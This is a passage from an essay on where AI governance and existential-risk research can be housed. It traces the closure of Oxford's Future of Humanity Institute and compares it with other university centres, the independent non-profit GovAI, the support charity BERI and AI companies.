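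Both sides have a point, but they are judging different things. The later work was better at explaining how knowledge is made, which probably helped STS win posts. It was less useful to officials deciding whether to permit a technology. Becoming a department didn't cause the whole change, because the Edinburgh and laboratory studies began in the 1970s, well before Cornell's merger. The older questions also survived, and Cutcliffe lists science, technology and public policy as a separate branch with its own graduate programmes.

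Jasanoff's experience at Harvard suggests that it is hard to have a wide audience and a secure discipline at once. She returned to the name "science, technology and society" in 2002 to attract scientists, engineers and scholars from other fields. They came, but she thinks this breadth made it harder to argue that the programme offered something no other unit did.

### Schools in Arizona and Canberra

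Some university leaders have tried to avoid the long wait by founding a new school from the start. Arizona State University opened its School for the Future of Innovation in Society in 2015, shortly before federal money for its nanotechnology centre ended. David Guston, who had directed the centre, became the school's first director. The school could appoint professors and award degrees up to the doctorate, which the centre's grant could not guarantee. Its name also does not tie it to a particular technology, so its staff could move on to AI when interest in nanotechnology faded.

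The Australian National University in Canberra opened a School of Cybernetics in 2021. Cybernetics is the study of feedback and control in systems that may include people, machines and their surroundings. The school grew out of the 3A Institute, which the anthropologist Genevieve Bell had founded in 2017 to study how to manage AI safely as it spreads. The institute was already teaching a small master's class, so the school opened with students as well as a research agenda.

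A school of this kind avoids the problem Pinch met at Cornell, because its professors don't need another department's approval. But it depends more on the university leaders who created it, at least until it has enough students and graduates to defend itself. Its graduates still have to find jobs elsewhere, and many will apply to ordinary departments that prefer people trained like their own members. Both schools are too young to compare with Cornell's department, which is 35 years old.

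### Absorption by computer science

A subject can also survive without a department if an established discipline takes it over. This seems to be happening to part of the research on AI and society. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, studied 101,919 arXiv preprints from 2014 to 2024 in AI, computer vision, computational linguistics, and computers and society.

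The researchers worked out each author's discipline from earlier publications. If at least 90% of an author's publications fell into one broad group, such as computer science and engineering, the author got that label. Anyone else got two labels. The researchers then trained a program on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise sentences that express an ethical value, such as fairness or safety, or deal with a social problem, such as misinformation. They ran it on the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions. As a second measure, they used a language model to extract each paper's main research question and checked whether that was also societal.

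Papers with social scientists or humanists among their authors paid far more attention to society, but over the decade they came to supply a much smaller share of the total:

| Authors | Societal sentences in an average paper | Papers with a societal main question | Share of all societal sentences, 2014 | Share of all societal sentences, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists only | 7.8% | 8% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
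| At least one social scientist or humanist, no natural scientists | 20.9% | 35% | 25.7% | 3.8% |

Teams that included natural scientists or medical researchers wrote the rest. Computer scientists working alone wrote a fairly steady majority of all the papers, so a growing share of the literature doesn't explain their gains. The share written by teams with social scientists did shrink.

Teams with social scientists may have written more societal sentences in 2024 than in 2014, even though their share fell by a factor of nearly seven (25.7 ÷ 3.8). They did if the total number of such sentences grew by more than that. Markus and colleagues also found no clear trend in how societal the papers were overall, so societal topics kept a roughly constant portion of the field's attention while computer scientists took over more of that work.

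The measure is broad. Medical imaging was one of the most common societal topics, so a paper about reading scans more accurately could count as much as one about regulating scanners. Text extraction problems also left the program without abstracts for 86% of the papers, so it relied mostly on introductions and conclusions. A conference that asks authors to discuss social impact could therefore raise a paper's score without changing the research.

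The choice of papers matters even more for governance. A political scientist who studies AI treaties will usually publish in a political science or law journal, which this dataset leaves out. Some social scientists may have moved to those journals as they became more interested in AI. Others may now count as computer scientists because they have published so much computational work. Markus and colleagues suggest that the hybrid field of computational social science, new ethics requirements at conferences and a general shift towards applied research all help explain the trend.

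Absorption into existing departments solves the job problem for some researchers. A computer science department has permanent posts and plenty of students, and it can hire someone who works on fairness in language models without creating anything new. But the department will tend to favour questions its members know how to answer, such as how to measure bias in a model, and leave aside whether a government should allow the model to be used. Brandt's subject would probably divide in the same way. Microbiologists could take over the study of how fast mirror bacteria might spread, but they would have little reason to hire someone who knows which inspectors a government would let into its laboratories.

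## Research centres inside universities: how they run and why some close

Researchers whose subject no department will take on usually work in a research centre. A centre legally belongs to its host faculty, though outsiders may think it is independent because it has its own name, director and donors. The host can bring a centre to a halt without closing it. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute had plenty of money in its last few years but was rarely allowed to hire.

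### What a centre needs from its host

A centre can't employ anyone or accept a grant in its own name, so the host university does both. Global Priorities Institute's *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics* (2020) advertises a junior post at another Oxford centre. The economist would report to that centre's assistant director, but the employer would be the Faculty of Philosophy. The contract was for one or two years, and the salary of £29,176 to £34,804 came from the university's pay scale.

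University rules also cover matters that have little to do with a centre's research. The journalist Tom Ough notes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the institute had to fit new staff into Oxford's pay structure, however much donors gave. In 2021 it moved into a building it shared with several charities, where regulations kept its staff out of the nap room. In 2022, according to Sandberg, it lost the ability to update its own website. None of these restrictions would close a centre, but they show that it controls little besides its research.

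The host has reasons for caution too. It may get some overhead and can claim credit in the REF, but it has to advertise every post, convene a panel, issue a contract and put the new person on the payroll. Short contracts multiply this work. Keeping ten posts filled for 30 years takes ten appointments if everybody stays, and 150 if everybody leaves after two years. An office that normally replaces a few retiring philosophers isn't set up to make that many appointments.

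A centre's relations with its university can depend heavily on one or two administrators. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh joined the Future of Humanity Institute in 2011, he found that his colleagues blamed the faculty's head of administration for blocking their plans. By his own account, he started meeting the administrator once a month, and together they found a way to do nearly everything the institute wanted. Sometimes this meant following a procedure that the institute had been ignoring. An arrangement like this takes very few resources, but it can end when either person changes jobs.

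### From three researchers to forty staff

Nick Bostrom was already a research fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty when James Martin's gift paid for the Future of Humanity Institute to open in 2005. He hired three researchers, and for years they shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a slightly older centre that also studied the ethics of new technology.

The early institute did well by ordinary academic standards. Sandberg reports that between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Its staff felt strong pressure to produce work other academics would recognise, partly because they had to compete for ordinary grants. Between 2013 and 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin also paid the institute £0.9 million for research on whether insurers were creating a shared danger by all relying on the same catastrophe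 models. Sandberg thinks this research was useful but not a natural fit.

Bostrom tried to protect his researchers from the usual demands of a university job. They didn't have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. He told Ough that he wanted to pick people like jewels and build a setting around them, with "the smallest possible number of distractions". This appealed to researchers, but it left the Future of Humanity Institute without the undergraduates who had helped Cornell's technology programme to last, and no Oxford degree relied on the institute for a course.

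More money arrived after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. By Sandberg's figures, the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given the institute about £4.4 million in its first decade or so. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, together more than three times that amount. The institute also won a €2 million grant from the European Research Council.

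Open Philanthropy's money came with few restrictions, so staff no longer had to do research just to bring in money. They set up their own teams on AI governance, biosecurity and other subjects. In 2018 the institute started a two-year programme for young researchers and a scholarship scheme for Oxford doctoral students, who came from subjects as different as law, engineering and zoology. By 2019 the institute had put desks in every available corner of its offices.

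The philosophy faculty was now responsible for an organisation in which most researchers were not philosophers. Ough writes that the institute had become larger than its host, but that must depend on who is counted, since many Oxford philosophers hold posts shared with colleges. It is more plausible that the institute had outgrown what the faculty's office could handle, because a large part of the 2018 grant went unspent.

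The unrestricted money may also have worsened relations with the faculty. When the institute needed ordinary grants, it produced the kind of papers that a philosophy faculty values. Once it no longer needed those grants, it had less reason to produce such papers, so the faculty was doing more administration for the institute and getting less work it valued in return.

### The freeze

Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new chair of the faculty arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment. In 2019 the institute's staff listed threats to its survival and voted on them. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a participant tells Ough that many people suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. The problem arrived about a year later, and the staff did not manage to prevent it.

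The Future of Humanity Institute blames the faculty for the freeze on hiring and fundraising that began in 2020, while Ough attributes the ban on hiring to the University of Oxford. The institute negotiated occasional exceptions. Former staff say the Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, could still recruit, which suggests Oxford had not stopped all its centres from hiring.

A hiring freeze does far more harm to a centre with short contracts than to a department. Suppose 40 people have contracts that last two and a half years on average, and the centre extends 30% of them, as this institute did. Each year 40% of the contracts end and 70% of those people leave, so the centre loses 28% of its staff:

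staff after n years = 40 × 0.72ⁿ

That leaves about 29 people after one year, 21 after two and 15 after three. A department of 40 permanent professors with 35-year careers would lose only three or four in that time. Bostrom's short contracts only worked if he could keep replacing the people who left.

The institute's researchers also had trouble accepting money they had already found. Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, led the institute's COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave. He wanted to forecast for the whole world and warn of a second wave, and a donor offered to pay. According to Ough, the grant was too difficult for the university to accept because part of it would have gone to hiring outside software engineers. Kulveit dropped the expansion. A grant that takes six months to process is useless for forecasting the next wave of an epidemic, though the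 delay may not matter much for a study of Aristotle.

The Future of Humanity Institute asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, but staff told the journalist Tom Ough that the university resented the pressure. The AI governance team, by then the institute's largest, left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter that praised the ideas of the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, and criticised his management. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thinks it set the institute back by about a year.

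By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to the size it had been five years earlier. Tanya Singh, a senior administrator who had sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that month. The faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

### The email and the closure

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to an online discussion group in 1996, when he was 23. In the email he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and written out a racial slur while describing how others would hear the claim. He had learned that a critic was about to publish the email. His apology called the email disgusting, but some of the institute's staff thought the apology was insensitive.

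The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for the institute. Staff wanted to know what would happen to them, but Ough heard that the university would not discuss it because it was a matter for the director, Bostrom, who was suspended. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He returned to his post.

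Senior staff had meanwhile been looking for a way to save the institute. They considered appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university altogether. They also talked with the physics faculty about moving the institute there. None of this happened, partly because staff were reluctant to give up their connection to Oxford. They suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the move to physics, but Ough offers no evidence beyond their suspicion.

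In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to ask for his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

### Why Oxford closed it

The university has said very little in public about closing the institute. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times, "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research," and said Oxford had decided to close the institute after such a review. The spokesperson also acknowledged the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work.

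The university's statement does not explain the decision. When Ough sent the university a detailed list of questions, it replied with the same statement. Bostrom told him that Oxford had been more specific in private, saying it did not have the operational capacity to manage the institute. Nearly everything else known about the dispute comes from people who worked at the institute, who disagree mostly about how much of the blame was their own.

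Many of them blame the faculty's bureaucracy. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the faculty meant the freezes and other measures to throttle the institute. Bostrom called the outcome "death by bureaucracy". He thinks the faculty was used to replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another every 40 years and could not adapt to an institute that changed its research plans often. The delays are well attested, and Kulveit's lost grant shows the damage they did. The claim that the faculty intended the damage is much harder to support, because slow approvals and refusals to hire could also come from an overworked office, and the people who made the decisions have not given their side.

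Other former staff think the institute was itself responsible for much of this. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", often over matters unrelated to its intellectual freedom. The faculty told staff off for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. The institute also bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Even Sandberg, who describes the faculty as suffocating the institute, concedes, "We did not invest enough in university politics and sociality". He adds that colleagues made serious mistakes in their messages to other parts of Oxford because they misjudged how people would take them.

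I find this testimony more persuasive than the claims of deliberate throttling, because these people were criticising an institute they had helped build and mostly admired. Forgotten SIM cards are a minor problem, but such problems probably contributed to the closure because each one used up some goodwill that the institute later needed for something important.

Cotton-Barratt wrote in a letter that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with his staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Singh knocked on Bostrom's office door only seven or eight times in five years, because staff knew how much he disliked interruptions. Carla Zoe Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told Ough that Bostrom's leadership was autocratic. She thinks his stubbornness is good in a philosopher but bad in someone who has to run an institute within a political organisation.

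Bostrom's defenders reply that the same stubbornness protected the institute's independence, and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agrees. He thinks Bostrom was right to resist pressure on the research but wrong to fight so often over procedure. Sandberg spreads the responsibility more widely. He says the institute kept an informal structure that suited a handful of people and should have replaced it as it grew. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, so he seems to think his mistake was staying so long.

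The faculty and the institute also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the faculty valued "peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals", while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers didn't think much of the institute. Cremer thinks much of its research was poor, but Seth Baum, who runs a think tank on catastrophic risks, says Bostrom and his colleagues backed up their public claims with significant research.

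Contributors to a forum discussion, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, disagreed about this too. One sympathised with Oxford because research and activism had become hard to tell apart, and cited a paper proposing a new British institute for biological security. Another replied that social scientists routinely publish recommendations for governments, many of them far more controversial. That is true of social scientists, but a philosophy faculty might still find such a paper harder to assess than a school of public policy would.

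Outsiders tend to think first of the email when explaining the closure. Bostrom asked the university whether the email had played a part and says he was told it had not. Oxford has neither contradicted nor confirmed his account publicly. The dates partly support him, since the freeze began more than two years before the email became public. Someone Oxford consulted in a review of the institute before the controversy wrote in the same forum discussion that relations were already "highly dysfunctional". The controversy could still have made Oxford less willing to rescue the institute in 2023, when it most needed support, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

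Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked there from its early years, said at a gathering afterwards that the closure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to bring it about. I think that is a little too generous to everyone involved. The disagreement over what counted as good work existed from the start, and Oxford tolerated it for 15 years. The rapid growth after 2017 and the poor relations with the faculty office were newer, and they fit the private explanation about operational capacity better than the other theories do. A full account from the faculty could change this assessment.

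Within four months of closing the institute, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same philosophy faculty, with new staff and a promise of big-picture thinking about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that Oxford designed the lab to replace the institute. The university had already said that its researchers would probably continue the work, so it may have objected more to how the institute operated than to what it studied.

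### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute had the same host and some of the same funders, but behaved much more like an ordinary academic unit. It opened in 2018 and used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how people can do the most good. It prioritised work unlikely to come from "the normal run of academic research", so its subjects were unusual, but it mostly wrote about them in forms that other academics already knew how to judge.

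The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists staff articles in several of the best-known philosophy journals, including *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. These articles covered longtermism, moral uncertainty, and how much weight to give tiny chances of enormous benefits. Some economists affiliated with the institute published related work in the *American Economic Review*.

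Some of this research challenged views popular with the field's donors. David Thorstad, who worked at the institute, published *High Risk, Low Reward* and *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. The first questions whether reducing existential risk has the astronomical value its advocates claim, and the second disputes a common argument about runaway AI progress. The institute therefore employed someone who argued against a central reason for funding it, though this doesn't prove that donors never influenced it.

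The institute did not offer degrees, but it put more effort into training than one would guess from its publications. It ran 20 academic workshops and a summer fellowship for early-career researchers. Its programme for economists who had not yet begun a doctorate sent 14 people to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and the London School of Economics. Economics departments will probably find these 14 easier to hire than a political science department would find Brandt, because they are training as economists first.

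The Global Priorities Institute also got some of its security from outside. Its founding director was the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, and her successor was the economist Eva Vivalt. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt wrote that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto and would return there in the autumn to teach. A director with a permanent post elsewhere takes less personal risk in running a temporary centre, but the centre has to find another director when she goes back.

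In 2025 Ough described the Global Priorities Institute as an organisation similar to Bostrom's, but "more academically legible", that had survived the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy. It closed later that year, at the end of July, after seven years. Its history gives the date of the closure but no reason for it. According to that history, a community of researchers will continue many threads of the institute's work.

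This institute gives no reason for its closure. It does not say whether the faculty closed it, as happened with the Future of Humanity Institute, or whether money ran out, staff wanted to leave, or its work was finished. The closure shows that a centre can publish in respected journals and still close, but not whether Oxford's treatment of centres was to blame.

### Four centres that are still open

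Four other university centres opened between 2012 and 2019 to work on related subjects. Cambridge has two of them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the social and ethical effects of AI. Georgetown University in Washington has the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises policymakers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley does technical research on building AI systems that reliably do what people want.

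The table lists them alongside the two Oxford institutes. The funding column includes only the main early grants, because centres often have several smaller ones at once.

| Centre | Host | Main early funding | Permanent posts | Teaching | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024 | Oxford philosophy faculty | Three-year grant, later renewed, then large gifts | Most researchers on contracts of two or three years | No required teaching; doctoral scholarships from 2018 | Books, papers, new concepts and policy advice |
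| Global Priorities Institute, 2018–2025 | Oxford philosophy faculty | Philanthropic grants | Fixed-term junior posts; second director on leave from Toronto | Fellowships and training before the doctorate | Journal articles and working papers |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, from 2012 | Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity | Seed money from Jaan Tallinn, then project grants | Mostly grant-funded researchers, with professors from other departments | Helps to teach a master's degree | Academic papers and policy advice |
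| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, from 2016 | Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity | £10 million over ten years | Mostly grant-funded researchers, with professors from other departments | Master's degrees in AI ethics | Academic papers and books |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, from 2019 | Georgetown's School of Foreign Service | $55 million over five years | Mainly analysts and fellows without tenure | No degree of its own; employs students | Policy reports, data and translations |
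| Center for Human-Compatible AI, from 2016 | Berkeley, mainly electrical engineering and computer science | $5.6 million over five years | Professors hold tenure in departments | Trains doctoral students enrolled in departments | Technical papers |

In 2023 Cambridge moved its two centres into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a third centre on human-inspired AI. The parent institute exists to study technology and society, so its administrators are less likely to find the centres' subjects strange. Its master's degrees also bring in fees and students, which neither Oxford institute had. This is closer to how Cornell's programme survived, although a master's course with a few dozen students gives a university much less reason to keep paying than an undergraduate course with hundreds.

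The Cambridge arrangement limits a director's freedom. Ó hÉigeartaigh left Oxford to become the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He says he was too junior to play the role that Bostrom played at Oxford, and had to work with a board of senior professors, mostly from outside the field. The resulting centre was quite different from the one he would have built. Professors with posts across the university can protect a centre in a dispute, but they will also want a say in what it does.

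Berkeley's centre needs the least from its university. Its leader, Stuart Russell, is a computer science professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and its doctoral students earn ordinary degrees in their departments. If the centre closed, Russell would still have his job and the students could still finish their degrees. But this works partly because the centre mostly studies how to build AI, which computer scientists already regard as their subject. A centre for Brandt's research on mirror bacteria would have more trouble finding a department where both its professors and its students belonged.

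Georgetown's centre is perhaps the most informative comparison with the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy paid for most of both, and gave Georgetown's much more money. Both hired many people without permanent academic posts, and neither depended on teaching. But Georgetown's centre is part of a school of international affairs in a capital city, where academics and former officials work together and short reports for Congress are familiar. The school may therefore have found the centre easier to understand, though differences in management could explain its survival just as well.

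None of the four has solved the problem of temporary funding. The Leverhulme grant was planned to last ten years from 2016, and Berkeley's centre received a second five-year grant from Open Philanthropy in 2021, so both were due to end around 2026. A centre's behaviour just after such a grant ends is better evidence of its security than its behaviour mid-grant, so the next few years should be more informative than the last ten.

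The six cases show that neither a large gift nor academic respectability guarantees a centre's survival. The Future of Humanity Institute closed with money unspent, and the Global Priorities Institute closed after publishing in leading journals. The cases can't show which features do keep a centre open, because the surviving centres differ from the closed ones in too many ways. Both closures also happened in Oxford's philosophy faculty, and the table would look much the same whether that faculty was unusually difficult for centres to work in or the two centres were unusually difficult to host.

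It is also too early to call the other four centres more durable. The Future of Humanity Institute lasted 19 years, while the oldest of the four, in Cambridge, is 14 and the youngest, at Georgetown, is seven. Anyone comparing these centres in 2018, when the institute was 13 years old and had just received £13.3 million, would probably have recommended it as the model to copy.

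## Independent institutes and AI companies as alternatives to the university

Some researchers avoid host faculties by working for an independent non-profit or an AI company. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the most useful case because it has worked both inside and outside a university.

### Why GovAI left Oxford

In 2021, when GovAI was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Oxford ruled out a dual appointment, without which GovAI could not remain an Oxford centre. GovAI had already considered setting up a non-profit, which it expected would have much lower administrative overhead and more room to expand. Most of GovAI's members were based at other universities, companies and think tanks,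 so it had less to lose by leaving than a centre whose staff all worked in Oxford.

The immediate cause of GovAI's departure was therefore a rule about outside employment, which many employers would apply to someone joining a large company. The philosophy faculty had also frozen the institute's hiring the year before, which may have made leaving more attractive, but GovAI did not give this as a reason.

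GovAI needed another host at first, so the charity Effective Ventures became its temporary fiscal sponsor. GovAI ran its own affairs, but the charity's trustees had legal authority over it. GovAI's first full year as an independent organisation was 2025.

### The conflict-of-interest objection

A reader of the 2021 announcement asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies while a DeepMind employee helped to lead it. New rules could affect the share price of Alphabet, which owns DeepMind. GovAI's research agenda included the question of when governments should take control of AI companies, and the reader worried about both what GovAI might publish and what it might avoid studying. The reader later withdrew a claim that Alphabet was obliged to maximise its share price, but stood by the objection.

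A member of GovAI replied that the organization would continue to study regulation, and that its policy work had seldom judged whether there should be more or less of it. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI company might be happy with researchers who seldom take a position on regulation.

When GovAI relaunched, it named Ben Garfinkel as acting director and made Dafoe its president, who advised the organisation and worked on research projects. It also adopted rules on conflicts of interest. Anyone with a moderate or strong conflict had to withdraw from the decision, and anyone with a strong conflict also could not share their opinions on it. GovAI said it did not accept donations from for-profit organisations at the time. A reader wanted a permanent ban, because the hope of future company money could also influence research.

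The withdrawal rule works best for a single identifiable decision, such as whether to publish a ranking of how responsibly AI companies behave. It has less effect on the choice of research topics, because people can drop a subject without a formal decision. Dafoe is not on the board that GovAI listed in its report for 2025, so his conflict is less of a concern now. But GovAI also advises AI companies on their safety policies, and some of its alumni go to work for them. Even with a rule for board members, a junior researcher who hopes for a job at DeepMind has a reason to be polite about the company.

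GovAI still criticises AI companies. In a 2025 analysis, its researchers raised concerns about policies that let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model.

### GovAI's growth and its current work

GovAI has grown quickly since it became independent. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, up from about 30 a year earlier, with six more due to start in January 2026. The research team grew from 11 to 17, and GovAI planned to expand it by another 25% to 50% during 2026. GovAI moved from Oxford to London in April 2025 and was setting up a second office in Washington. The Future of Humanity Institute could not have grown like this in its last four years, even with enough money.

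GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. About 60% went on staff, 20% on offices and equipment, and 20% on other costs, such as contractors, events and travel. It also had to build the administration that a university would have supplied. In its report, GovAI names 11 new research scholars and 11 new operations staff, including two hiring specialists and a lawyer. It is unclear whether GovAI saved as much as it expected, because some of the operations staff are there to support future growth and the figures can't be compared directly with Oxford's overhead. But it clearly gained control, since its administrators work for its own director.

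GovAI still relies heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which provided most of its money in its early years as a non-profit. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records a grant of $2.8 million, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* records another of $441,613. Together these equal 27% of GovAI's spending in 2025, though grants can cover more than one year, and GovAI received at least one other grant that May. Its other funders that year included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

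Much of GovAI's recent research deals with decisions that governments and companies already face. One researcher found that a large data centre costs about as much in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States. Another, Luca Righetti, tried to use tests of AI models' biological knowledge to estimate the danger they pose. He assumed that AI would enable another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would help them plan an attack. Under those assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year.

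Dividing 12,000 deaths by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends on rare but very deadly events. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) reviewed the report and reached similar median figures, although all the forecasters were very uncertain. A political science journal would have struggled to assemble such a panel, but readers must trust that GovAI chose its reviewers well.

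Independence has probably led GovAI to work on shorter-term questions, because officials and companies now ask it for advice and its donors can see when that advice is followed. But the subject has changed too. Garfinkel writes that when GovAI's predecessor began ten years ago, the idea that AI would transform the world in the coming decades was speculative. In 2026 he thinks the transformation has begun, so ministers now have to deal with some questions that were once about the distant future. GovAI's plans for 2026 included research on the automation of AI development and on military uses of AI.

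### A charity that hires and buys for university groups

Researchers can also stay at a university and have an outside organization do their hiring and buying. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that Andrew Critch founded in 2017, does this for free for academics who study existential risk. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty*, BERI's head gives examples of this help, such as paying a contractor in another country or hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice. BERI also buys equipment, software and food, and gives researchers access to an Uber account.

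If Brandt needed someone to translate Chinese laboratory regulations before a conference next week, her university might not approve the contract in time. BERI could hire and pay the translator, and Brandt would keep her university post and library access. BERI also hires people like the outside software engineers Kulveit wanted for his COVID-19 forecasts.

BERI can also employ researchers for longer. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* describes a $705,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to support BERI's work with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Part of the money paid for machine learning researchers BERI had hired.

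At the start of 2024, BERI was working with 37 university groups and had a full-time core staff of only two. In January 2022, it surveyed 58 people it had helped, and 28 replied. They said that 35% of the projects would not have happened without BERI, and that 54% would have gone ahead but more slowly or with more work for them. The true effect is probably smaller, because BERI mostly surveyed people it had helped recently, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. Even so, if BERI saved a few weeks on half of these projects, it did so cheaply.

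BERI can't fix the larger problems of a university centre, because it can't award tenure or make a faculty renew a researcher's contract. A university could also object if a centre did too much of its business through an outside charity, since the university would still be answerable for the centre's work. BERI also depends on donors. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Both also funded university centres directly, so using BERI may not reduce a centre's dependence on them.

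### The three kinds of employer

The table describes typical arrangements for researchers who work on AI governance. Individual employers vary a good deal.

| | University centre | Independent non-profit | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of hiring | Often slow, because the host faculty must approve posts | Fast once the money arrives | Fast once managers agree to the post |
| Pay | University pay scale | Set by the institute, usually below company pay | Usually the highest, often with shares |
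| Job security | Mostly fixed-term contracts | Temporary posts, or open-ended ones that depend on donations | Open-ended posts, but the company can cut the team |
| Degrees | Through a department | None | None |
| Access to AI systems | Public and open models, or more by agreement | Public and open models, or more by agreement | Unreleased models and internal data |
| Freedom to publish | High | High, within the institute's priorities | The company can restrict it |
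| Main source of money | Grants and gifts | Mostly gifts | Investors and customers |

Independent institutes don't offer much more security than university centres. GovAI supported 15 research scholars in 2025 in one-year visiting posts, shorter than most contracts at the Future of Humanity Institute. It has since given some of them more permanent roles, but it has to raise about $12 million a year to keep everyone.

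According to its accounts, GovAI spent about $7.1 million on staff. It had about 35 staff on average, plus three-month fellows who together did the work of about 20 full-time people. That comes to roughly $130,000 each, including payroll taxes and visas, though fellows probably receive less than this and permanent staff more.

How much access to AI systems matters depends on the project. A researcher studying whether a company follows its own safety policy needs internal records, which outsiders may never get, while one designing an AI treaty can do most of the work from public documents. A job at an AI company would be almost useless to Brandt unless she stopped studying mirror bacteria, but a non-profit could hire her regardless of what political scientists think of her articles.

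### How many researchers move to industry

Universities are losing some of their most promising AI researchers to companies. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) cite a model that Jurowetzki and colleagues built in 2025 from nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the next year as researchers with ten years' experience and average citations.

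The figure of 100 is a ratio between two very different groups, so it doesn't measure how many people leave. If an average veteran had a 1 in 2,000 chance of moving in a given year, a young star would have a 1 in 20 chance, and most young stars would still be at a university the following year. These odds are invented, but they show that the ratio can be very large even when the loss is fairly modest.

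High pay is one attraction of AI companies. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, but that researcher had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents, and a specialist in treaties is unlikely to get a similar offer. Academics also care about being able to publish. Sanders and Schneier report that industry jobs that let researchers publish attract people at salaries about 20% lower than comparable jobs that don't.

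Sanders and Schneier conclude that universities should raise pay for junior researchers, protect intellectual freedom, and give credit towards tenure for advising governments, rather than try to match company salaries. Credit for advising would help people who study technology governance more than it would help most computer scientists. They also praise Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and a national computing centre built and published along with its data. Academics can examine Apertus in a way they can't examine a company's private model. However, its makers did not try to match the most advanced systems, which worry governance researchers most.

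Reliable figures on who produces AI safety and governance research are harder to find, partly because co-authors often have different kinds of employer. GovAI's report lists 28 publications, reports and working papers for 2025, one of which has 44 authors. Independent institutes are adding staff. The Institute for Law & AI, which does legal research and advises governments and companies, grew from 20 to 28 people in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. But staff numbers aren't enough to determine what share of the research comes from institutes, because universities and companies may also have expanded.

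### Bengio's call to leave AI companies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly shared his concern.

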